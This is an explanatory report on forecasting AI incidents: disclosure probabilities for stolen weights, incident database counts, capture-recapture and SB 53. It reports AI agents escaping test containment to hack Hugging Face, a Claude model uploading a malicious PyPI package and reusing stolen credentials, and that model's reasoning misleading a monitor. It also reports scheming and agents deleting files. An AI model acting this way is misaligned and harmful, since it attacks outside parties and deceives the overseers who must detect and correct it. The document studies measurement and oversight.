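A range can also describe one person's uncertainty, which should be treated differently from a disagreement between two people. Someone who thinks d is equally likely to be 30% or 90%, and that the chance of a theft is the same either way, should use the average, 60%. Dividing an 18% disclosure forecast by 60% gives a theft probability of 30%. Using 30% and 90% separately gives theft probabilities of 60% and 20%, and averaging those gives 40%. That is too high, because this person's estimate of the chance of a theft doesn't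 depend on d.

Forecasters can also answer a paired, checkable question about past breaches, such as what share of the known 2025 breaches at AI companies the companies themselves disclosed within 90 days. The answers show how closely each forecaster's view of corporate openness matches what companies do.

#### The OpenAI breach of 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's executives told employees at a staff meeting that April but decided not to tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't inform the FBI either, since they took the hacker for a private individual and knew of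 no link to another country's government.

The story came out on 4 July 2024, more than 14 months after the staff meeting, because two people who knew about the breach talked to the newspaper. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before, but without the details that a forecasting question would need. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI had not publicly reported the breach before the story. OpenAI later told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the underlying problem.

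This breach wouldn't have counted in the Manifold market, because it came too early and the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. But it can still be used to test estimates of d. Suppose two forecasters had estimated the chance that OpenAI would disclose such a breach by the end of 2023, given that one had occurred, and one said 80% while the other said 30%. OpenAI didn't disclose the breach by then, so their Brier scores would be 0.64 and 0.09.

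The executives' reason for silence would also apply to many thefts of weights, since a thief can copy a model without touching customer records. Their belief that the hacker was a private individual wouldn't apply to a theft by a foreign intelligence service, and reporting laws have changed since 2023. We can't tell from one old case how much these differences matter, but given that case, anyone who sets d at 90% should explain what has changed.

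Companies' record on disclosure looks better in more recent breaches. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* covers a May 2026 attack on a widely used software library, through which hackers obtained a limited number of credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, but it was fairly easy to admit because the wider hacking campaign was already public and OpenAI said the attackers had taken little.

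Fireworks, which provides AI infrastructure to other businesses, had less choice about disclosure. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered a breach on 6 October 2026 and suffered another later that month. Hackers took billing information, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks notified the affected customers and published an updated notice on 9 November. One customer, the software company Notion, published its own notice. A company that has to notify its customers can hardly expect to keep a breach secret, but after a theft of weights it may have no one to notify.

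#### Why the score for d is biased

The OpenAI breach can serve as a test only because somebody leaked it. Otherwise, no list of known breaches would include it, and no forecaster would have lost points for expecting disclosure.

Suppose attackers steal model weights ten times. The labs disclose four of the thefts before the deadline, a journalist uncovers a fifth two years later, and the other five never become public. The labs disclosed 40% of the thefts in time, but a question writer who looks back at the known cases would count four out of five and conclude that the rate was 80%. A forecaster who correctly expected 40% would look too pessimistic.

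Paired questions about past breaches have the same bias, so their results are better treated as a rough upper limit. Ransomware researchers can sometimes compare public reports with surveys of victims or with criminals' own records, but nobody has a comparable count of thefts of model weights. For now, an estimate of d depends on past breaches and on judgments about detection. If a lab has a 50% chance of noticing a theft and a 60% chance of disclosing one that it notices, d is 30%.

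### When the lab is wrong

The Manifold market requires a lab to believe that someone stole its weights, and the lab could be mistaken. Its security team might find that an intruder copied several terabytes from a server that held a model, and the lab might announce a theft as a precaution. If investigators found a month later that the files were old training data, the announcement would still meet the criteria.

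Suppose the chance of such an announcement, when no theft has occurred, is 3%. The table shows what that does to the 18% forecast.

| Disclosure probability (d) | Chance of a theft if f = 0 | Chance of a theft if f = 3% | Chance that a Yes is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| 60% | 30% | 26% | 12% |
| 30% | 60% | 56% | 7% |

The theft probability falls by only three or four percentage points, compared with the 40 points between the top and bottom rows. For an 18% forecast, knowing how often labs stay silent is therefore more useful than knowing how often they raise a false alarm.

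False alarms matter more when the forecast is low. The Metaculus question about the July agents stood at 7%. If a theft had a 50% chance of being confirmed and false confirmations never happened, that implied a 14% chance of a theft. If the chance of a false confirmation, f, is 3%, the implied chance falls to 0.04/0.47, or about 9%. Three percent is probably too high for that question, since it requires confirmation, but even a small f greatly lowers the implied chance of a theft when the forecast is close to f.

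Question writers can change both d and f by choosing which sources to accept. Another Manifold market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…*, accepts an attribution by a Western intelligence agency, or sanctions or an indictment that cites the theft. A statement by the victim or a report by a major cybersecurity firm can also count if corroborated. Accepting government sources raises d, because prosecutors might reveal a theft that a lab had kept quiet. Requiring corroboration for private reports lowers f but also excludes some true reports. The market also requires someone to name a Russian culprit, so it would not pay out if a lab announced only that unknown hackers had stolen its best model.

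## AI incident databases: from the number of records to the rate of incidents

The market on stolen weights pays out after one announcement, however many thefts there were. Forecasters can also predict how many incidents will occur, and the count usually comes from one of two public sources, the AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Both sources count records, and how that count relates to the number of incidents depends on the reporting fraction, r, the share of individual incidents that end up publicly reported or recorded.

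### What one entry counts

Contributors to the AI Incident Database send in news articles, and sometimes academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. Editors then decide whether each submission describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. An incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so near misses and unproven allegations count. The database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues described it in 2026.

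The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database depends heavily on its lead editor, Daniel Atherton. A leaderboard on the database's website credits him with 902 new incidents, roughly 60% of the total. If he took a long break, the number of new records would probably fall even if AI systems failed as often as before.

Editors also have to decide what counts as a single incident. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 1,000 people, that could be one incident or 1,000. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some patterns of incidents are ambiguous in this way and that some uncertainty is unavoidable.

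The OECD's monitor is automated. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A commercial news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening.
2. Language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents (an AI system led to actual harm), hazards (it could plausibly have done so) and unrelated events.
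3. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar entries and decides whether to merge them.

The OECD's monitor collects articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor, about ten times as many entries as in the AI Incident Database.

### Ten entries for one intrusion

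The four-day limit matters most for big stories. At least ten of the monitor's entries from July and August 2026 cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents:

- **20 July:** *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, from before anyone had named the developer.
- **21 July:** *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, after OpenAI's statement.
- **25 July:** *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach*, after news that OpenAI had missed the breach for days.
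- **26 July:** *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, which has the wrong date for the break-in (22 July).
- **28 July:** *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, with a second victim.
- **28 July:** *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*, with four other platforms.
- **31 July:** *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, on OpenAI's wider investigation.
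- **6 August:** *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face*, the day after OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat conference.
- **23 August:** *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, which combines cases from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic after Alabama opened an investigation.
- **27 August:** *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*, on a new product feature.

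The first four entries are about the same break-in. Some of the others add new victims or companies, so they aren't pure duplicates, but a new round of news prompted each one. The agents had finished by 13 July, a week before the earliest entry.

The AI Incident Database has one record for the intrusion, Incident 1604, and includes later discoveries in that record's timeline, which runs to 25 September. One of the database's index pages lists 12 reports under that number. The intrusion therefore adds one to a count of incidents and about 12 to a count of reports. A break-in that no journalist hears of would probably add nothing to either count.

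Cleaning the data can change a trend as well as a total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the increase from nearly tenfold to threefold, and the remaining counts are too small to show much about the trend.

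### Two forecasts of record counts

At a forecasting hackathon in 2025, a team used the AI Incident Database to forecast yearly totals up to 2030. They mainly used Poisson regression, which assumes that each year's count varies randomly around an expected value and fits a curve to the expected values. They let the curve bend in 2021, when records began to rise faster, and gave recent years more weight. Because 2025 was unfinished, they scaled up its count to cover the full year. They used a second model to divide the totals among seven kinds of risk, and ran repeated simulations to produce a range of possible outcomes.

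The team put the 2025 total at about 215 incidents and the 2030 total at roughly 1,250 to 2,500, with 90% confidence, and described this as a 6- to 11-fold increase. But their table lists 215 as the total for 2024 and 302 as the median forecast for 2025. Starting from 302, the increase is 4- to 8-fold.

To test the model, the team forecast each of three past years from the data before it:

| Year | Forecast | Recorded |
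|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The forecasts were too low all three times, but missed by an average of 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple extrapolation of recent growth. Three one-year forecasts are weak evidence for a five-year forecast. The team also deliberately made its ranges wide enough to include all three results, and it didn't let any category of incident shrink in its simulations, so some of the growth was assumed.

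The team also acknowledged that the model assumes steady reporting and indefinite growth, that it ignores future laws, and that one person had compiled about half of the underlying reports. It noted that it was forecasting recorded incidents and not all AI harms, although its headline result referred simply to "AI incidents".

The second forecast has a much shorter range. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question posed by the drug company Roche on a public forecasting site, was about how many healthcare entries the OECD's monitor would show for February to May 2026. The same months had 59 entries in 2024 and 103 in 2025. On the question's opening day, forecasters gave these probabilities:

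| Entries, February to May 2026 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% |
| 75 to 104 | 7% |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% |
| 135 to 164 | 18.5% |
| 165 or more | 2% |

A question like this is easy to settle because the site's staff only have to read the monthly totals off a chart, but it is much less clear what the total measures. It counts a hazard the same as a death. A hospital scandal that stayed in the news for six weeks could add ten entries, which is a third of the width of one answer range.

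Past growth is also hard to interpret because the OECD changed its method in November 2024, between the two periods available to forecasters, and has been reclassifying older entries since. Part of the rise from 59 to 103 may therefore come from new software.

### Why counts can't separate incidents from reporting

Suppose incidents happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, and a database records each one with probability r, also independently. The number of incidents in a year then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly n incidents is e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!. To find the chance of exactly k records, take every possible number of incidents n, multiply its probability by the chance that exactly k of the n get recorded, and add up the results:

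P(k records) = Σ [e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!] × [n! / (k! × (n − k)!)] × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

The sum runs over every n from k upwards. The n! cancels, and the terms containing (1 − r) add up to e^(λ(1 − r)). That leaves

P(k records) = e^(−λr) × (λr)^k / k!

This is the same distribution with λr in place of λ, a result statisticians call thinning. If there are 40 incidents a year and the database records 25% of them, records arrive as they would if there were 10 incidents a year and the database recorded all of them.

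λ and r appear in the formula only as a product. Forty incidents with 25% recorded, 20 with 50% and 100 with 10% all produce the same pattern of counts. Twenty more years of data would give a better estimate of the 10 but no information about which of the three is right.

Likewise, growth in records is not enough to determine growth in incidents. Suppose the hackathon team's 215 records were 10% of 2,150 incidents. If there were six times as many records in 2030, those 1,290 records could be 30% of 4,300 incidents, which would mean that incidents had doubled and the reporting fraction had tripled. They could also be 60% of 2,150 incidents, with no increase in incidents, or 5% of 25,800, a twelvefold increase.

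Some outside knowledge of the reporting fraction, r, limits how much of a rise in records could come from increased reporting. If r started at 50%, it can at most double, to 100%, so a sixfold rise in records means that incidents have at least tripled.

Data on chatbots and self-harm come close to a real example. Mengesha and colleagues found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of user numbers, they also estimated that the number of American users' conversations about suicide or self-harm that had gone badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, or 1.7-fold. If both figures are right, records per bad conversation rose about 3.6-fold.

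The comparison is rough because most bad conversations never lead to an event that newspapers would report, and half of the 12 records were safety tests or broad accounts of the problem rather than individual cases. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Even so, the comparison shows how misleading the records could be. The researchers estimated that conversations on these subjects had tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the chance of any one going badly had fallen.

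For the OECD's monitor, the formula needs a third factor, the average number of entries per recorded incident. If that average rises from 1 to 2 because stories stay in the news longer, the count doubles even if λ and r stay the same.

### From a yes-or-no forecast to a rate

Thinning also makes it possible to turn a single probability into a rate. Suppose forecasters see a 60% chance that a database will record at least one AI break-in next year. In a Poisson distribution with an average of λr, the chance of no records is e^(−λr), so

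1 − e^(−λr) = 0.60

λr = −ln(0.40) ≈ 0.92

The forecast implies an average of 0.92 records a year. If the database records 25% of break-ins, the rate λ is 0.92 / 0.25, or about 3.7 break-ins a year. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is then 1 − e^(−3.7), or about 97%.

Dividing 60% by r, which is 25%, gives 240%, which can't be a probability. Division worked for stolen weights because the divisor was the disclosure probability, d. When several incidents are likely, d is higher than r because only one of them has to become public. Here d is about 62%, and dividing 60% by 62% gives the correct 97%.

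The two calculations nearly agree when the forecast is low, because a second incident is then unlikely. This table keeps r at 25%:

| Chance of at least one record | Expected incidents (λ) | Chance of at least one incident | Result of dividing by r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.25 | 22% | 24% |
| 20% | 0.89 | 59% | 80% |
| 60% | 3.7 | 97% | 240% |

The conversion assumes that forecasters have a single rate in mind, but they may not for a new kind of incident. Someone might think there is a 60% chance that agents have become capable of break-ins and there will be one a week, and a 40% chance that they haven't and there will be none. With r at 25%, weekly break-ins would produce about 13 records a year, so this person also gives a 60% chance of at least one record. The conversion would turn that forecast into a 97% chance of at least one break-in and an expected number of 3.7, but this person's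 actual figures are 60% and about 31.

A forecasting site could tell these views apart by collecting probabilities for zero records, exactly one, and two or more. A forecaster with a fixed average of 0.92 records would put about 37% on exactly one record, while the all-or-nothing forecaster would put close to 0% on it.

### Estimating what two databases both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents.

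Suppose one database holds 200 incidents, another holds 150, and 60 are in both. The first database has 60 of the second's 150 incidents, or 40%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first database has about 40% of all incidents too, and the total is 200 / 0.40 = 500. The general formula is

total = (size of first list × size of second list) / number in both

The two databases hold 290 different incidents between them, so the estimate implies that another 210 are in neither. The method also gives separate estimates of λ and r, which a single count can't provide.

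The lists have to be independent, meaning that an incident in one is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases that rely on the same newspapers are not independent. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred but only 500 reached the news. The first database includes 40% of the reported incidents (200), the second includes 30% (150), and by chance they share 12% (60). The formula gives 500, which is the number of incidents that made the news. It misses the other 500 because they had no chance of entering either list.

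Uneven news coverage lowers the estimate further. Both databases are likely to include a widely reported fatal crash, and both may miss an incident reported in only one local paper. Their overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and a larger overlap means a smaller estimated total.

Poor matching instead raises the estimate. If a researcher recognises only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because the headlines differ, the estimate rises from 500 to 750. Matching is difficult because the OECD's monitor can have ten entries for one intrusion. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help merge the two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. The merged list has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor, so the other two databases together held 32% of the list.

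The merged list leaves out everything that all three missed, so that 32% isn't an estimate of r. An independent list would have to come from somewhere other than the press. Companies' public filings are one candidate, but Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Insurers' claims records might work better, because a company that wants a payout has to describe what went wrong.

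### What pushes the counts up or down

| What happens | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Journalists become more interested in AI | Raises it |
| A story stays in the news beyond the four-day limit | Raises the OECD's |
| General articles about a problem enter as incidents | Raises it |
| Companies or researchers search harder | Raises it |
| Users mistake an ordinary error for something worse | Raises it |
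| Incidents become too routine to make the news | Lowers it |
| Companies and their staff keep quiet | Lowers it |
| Recent incidents have yet to reach the editors | Lowers it for the latest months |
| Editors put several related events under one title | Lowers the AI Incident Database's |

A constant bias barely distorts a trend. If a database always misses 90% of incidents, its count still doubles when incidents double. But several recent studies suggest that the bias changes over time, which would make the trend misleading.

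*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI Incident Database with a better record of driverless-car collisions, a check that is rarely possible for AI incidents. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Between 2019 and early 2025, the state received up to 22 reports a month, while the database never had more than four driverless-car incidents a month. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 that they were unrelated. Allowing for late reporting raised it to no more than 0.20.

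Part of the mismatch is chance, since counts between zero and four vary widely even when the reporting fraction is steady. The database also covers incidents outside California, and the state's reports include bumps too minor for news coverage. Even so, a forecaster would have learned very little from the database about whether collisions were rising in California.

Media attention also shifts between subjects. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some make up a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking share. Because these are shares, a burst of stories about cyberattacks makes health incidents look less common even if their number hasn't changed.

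Some researchers have tried to correct for attention by measuring it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared chats that seemed to show scheming, which means an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its users or developers don't share. They also included related behaviour, such as ignoring a direct instruction. After filtering and removing duplicates, they had 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while their measure of attention, the number of posts that seemed to be about scheming, rose only 1.7-fold.

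If the number of posts tracks people's willingness to report, dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold rise in incidents. This estimate could be too low, because more incidents would lead to more posts. It could be too high if users had become better at saving convincing screenshots, since the count included only posts with clear evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list more capable models, wider use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes, but don't claim to know how much each contributed.

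They are more confident that many incidents are missing. Professional developers often can't share what happens at work, and many people who see an agent misbehave never post about it. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of the incidents they found on X, probably because the news seldom covers incidents like an agent deleting a programmer's files.

λ also depends on how much AI is used, since it is the amount of use multiplied by the rate of incidents per use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insurance for AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) compared growth in incidents with growth in use. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on matters such as banned accounts. It roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. Their usage index, based on user numbers, messages, computing volume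 and business spending, grew by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by more than 80% over the two years, which they take as a sign that AI is becoming more reliable.

The ratio would also have fallen by 80% if safety had not improved but the share of incidents reported had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level. Trout and colleagues say that media attention inflates the AI Incident Database's count as AI becomes more popular, but they suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs this. If they are right, the database exaggerates the improvement. The company figures probably have the opposite bias, because a company that spends more on detection finds more accounts to ban, and it bans many of them before they cause harm.

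The researchers recalculated the ratio with one or two data series left out, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The fall therefore doesn't depend on a single odd series, but this check can't detect a decline in reporting that affects most of the series at once. When the researchers compared OpenAI's moderation figures with messages to ChatGPT alone, the ratio fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025.

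## Ransomware and crime surveys: measuring what share of events is reported

Nobody has measured the reporting fraction, r, for AI incidents, but investigators and statisticians have measured it for some other events that often go unreported. They used a second source of information that didn't depend on anyone reporting the events.

### Hive's list of victims

Hive was a ransomware group that broke into organisations' computers, encrypted their files and demanded money for the key. In late July 2022 the FBI secretly got into Hive's network. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) announced the following January that agents had been taking the decryption keys and offering them to victims, sparing them $130 million in ransom demands. Hive had targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries.

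Because the FBI was inside Hive's network, it could see attacks whether or not the victims asked for help. FBI director Christopher Wray estimated at a press conference that only 20% of Hive's victims had reported potential issues to law enforcement during the seven-month operation, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push* (Kochman, 2023) gives the same figure for victims worldwide.

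At a reporting rate r of 20%, each report represents about five attacks. If 60 of Hive's victims had reported to police, a good estimate of the total number of victims would have been 300.

Wray's 20% is a round number, and he was using it to urge more victims to come forward, so it isn't a precise measurement. It also covers only one gang and measures reports to the authorities, many of which never become public. A forecasting question that required a news story to resolve yes would need a different r.

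### Asking households about crime

The US National Crime Victimization Survey measures crime without relying on police records. In a typical year, interviewers question about 240,000 people in 150,000 households. They ask everyone aged 12 or older about crimes they experienced in the previous six months, and whether the police found out. The survey samples addresses at random within selected areas, so whether a household called the police doesn't affect its chance of being included.

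Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, estimate that there were 23.3 violent crimes per 1,000 people in 2024 and that the police learned of 11.2 of them. Dividing 11.2 by 23.3 gives an r of 48%. The share varies widely by type of crime:

| Crime | Police learned of it, 2023 | Police learned of it, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
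| Burglary and trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape and sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Police records alone could badly mislead readers about changes in robbery and sexual assault. The estimated number of robberies fell by 12% between the two years, but the number known to the police rose by 52%, from about 310,000 to 471,000. The estimated number of rapes and sexual assaults rose by 17%, while the number known to the police fell by 40%.

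Part of this is probably noise. Only half of the usual sample answered the standard questionnaire in 2024, because the other half tested a new one, and there are only about two robberies a year per 1,000 people. The changes in the number of robberies and sexual assaults were not statistically significant, although the changes in the shares known to the police were. Even with a sample of 109,341 people, r can be hard to estimate precisely.

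The survey also leaves out homicide, because it relies on interviews with victims. Victims who chose not to tell the police about a crime may not tell an interviewer either, which would make the true r lower than the survey's estimate.

### Would the same methods work on AI companies?

Both methods depend on the victim knowing about the crime. Ransomware victims find out because the gang has to demand payment, and people generally notice when they are robbed.

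The victims of AI agents often don't notice the attack. In one incident that Anthropic found in its old test runs, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. A survey of the 15 systems' owners would probably have found few who knew that an AI model had attacked them. When an agent misbehaves entirely inside its developer's network, as OpenAI's agents did with the company's package service, there is no outside victim to survey.

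That leaves only the developer to report the incident, and it may not have noticed either. Anthropic missed the January break-in in its first search because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Its later, wider search, in which software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, found all four known incidents. This is only mildly reassuring, because a search that catches 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic's staff already knew what those four looked like.

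Some incidents are hard to detect even when someone checks the transcript. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. A company's own list of incidents may therefore omit those in which the model's reasoning is most misleading.

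The other condition is a list or sample of events that doesn't depend on reporting. The FBI had Hive's records, and the crime survey has its random addresses. An auditor could draw a random sample of a developer's transcripts, but serious incidents are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it searched. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. In practice, the auditor would have to search nearly all the transcripts with software, which could miss some incidents.

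Some AI incidents meet both conditions. A programmer usually notices when an agent deletes a folder, so a survey could ask a random sample of programmers whether that had happened to them in the past six months and whether they had posted about it. The answers would give an estimate of r for deleted folders, but not for break-ins during a company's internal tests.

### Reviewers who see unpublished material

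The closest equivalent so far to the FBI's access to Hive is an outside reviewer reading an AI company's private material. The big difference is that the company invites the reviewer and decides what to show.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* drew on the internal version of the August report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

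A company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed, so the review is a reason to lower d for Anthropic and to be less reassured by a year without disclosures. The review doesn't show how far to lower d.

To calculate r, the reviewers would have needed to know how many incidents happened in some period and how many of those became public. They had only a report, without the underlying logs, and its examples weren't a complete list because Anthropic had picked them to support an argument about risk. If the internal version had contained ten examples and the public version four, 40% would only be the share of those examples Anthropic chose to publish. Any incident Anthropic had missed would be absent from both versions.

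A list with an exact count can also fail to give a good estimate of r. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Twenty-four came from public documents, 18 from METR's own tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The public share of the list, 24 out of 44 or 55%, is a poor estimate because METR chose the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating in its tests. Leaving those out gives 24 out of 26, or 92%, which is no better. METR had gathered the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Two private incidents from four large companies probably reflect what the companies were willing to share. METR warned that it couldn't rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to report or catch.

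Reviewers are getting more access. METR has an initial eight weeks to investigate the four Claude incidents, can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and can question employees, who have permission to share confidential information. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also promised evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and reporting incidents would be part of their job. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Those are good reasons to doubt that METR could force Anthropic to change its behaviour. But to measure r, it would be enough for evaluators to decide which logs to search and to be allowed to publish the totals.

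Permission to publish isn't guaranteed. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A count of incidents would help competitors much less than research details would, so Anthropic might allow it, though it would have other reasons to dislike the publicity.

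### What an audit could show

Suppose auditors get full access to several companies' logs for one year. They find 12 incidents that meet a forecasting question's criteria, and 3 of the 12 are already public. The best estimate of r is 3/12, or 25%.

Twelve is a small number, so r could be quite different from 25%. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 5% to 57%. Its ends come from asking which values of r would make the audit's result surprising:

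- If r were 5.5%, three or more of the 12 incidents would become public only 2.5% of the time.
- If r were 57%, three or fewer would become public only 2.5% of the time.

If 8 incidents become public the next year, dividing 8 by 25% gives an estimate of 32 incidents in all. Dividing by the ends of the interval gives a range of about 14 (8 ÷ 0.57) to 145 (8 ÷ 0.055).

Even a range that wide would rule out the view that nearly all incidents become public, and it would give forecasters a measured r to use in the thinning formula instead of a guess. A larger audit would narrow the range considerably. If auditors found 120 incidents, 30 of them public, the interval for r would be about 18% to 34%, and 8 public incidents would imply a total of 24 to 46.

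The interval accounts only for chance, and other errors could be larger. If the auditors found all 3 public incidents but only half of the hidden ones, there were 18 hidden incidents and r was 3/21, or 14%. The estimate for the next year would then be 56 instead of 32. The interval also assumes that each incident becomes public independently, but one disclosure often leads to others. And r may change from year to year, as it seems to have for robbery.

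### Severe incidents

An audit's r is an average over all the incidents it finds, most of which are probably minor. Severe incidents matter more for estimating catastrophic risk, and they may become public much more or much less often than minor ones.

In the crime survey, the police usually learn of a larger share of serious offences than of less serious ones. They heard about 69% of aggravated assaults but only 40% of simple assaults, and Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS* reports a figure of 75% for violent crimes involving a firearm. Rape and sexual assault are the exception, at 24%. Victims may not report a very serious crime because they fear reprisal or doubt that the police would help.

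Severe AI incidents could also be either more or less likely to be disclosed than minor ones. A severe incident is more likely to hurt an outsider who complains, and more employees will know about it. But the company has more to lose from lawsuits and bad publicity, so it has more reason to keep the incident quiet if nobody outside has noticed.

Using one r for all incidents can therefore give a very wrong answer. Suppose there are 100 minor incidents and 10 severe ones, and 20% of the minor and 70% of the severe incidents become public. The public sees 20 minor incidents and 7 severe ones, so the overall r is 27/110, or about 25%. An analyst who divides the 7 severe incidents by that r gets about 29, nearly three times the true number. If companies hid severe incidents better than minor ones, the same calculation would underestimate the number of severe incidents.

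A separate r for severe incidents would help, but it would be hard to estimate because an audit of 12 incidents might include only two severe ones. If one of the two were public, the estimate would be 50%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 99%. With so few cases, it would be more useful for the auditors to explain how each severe incident came to light, or why it didn't, than to publish a percentage.

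## California's SB 53: how a reporting law changes a disclosure forecast

A government can legally require a company to report hidden incidents that an auditor could count only with the company's permission. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the largest AI models to report some incidents to the state. Those reports don't automatically become public, and the act covers far fewer incidents than its name suggests.

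### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
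- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or evades its developer's or user's control.

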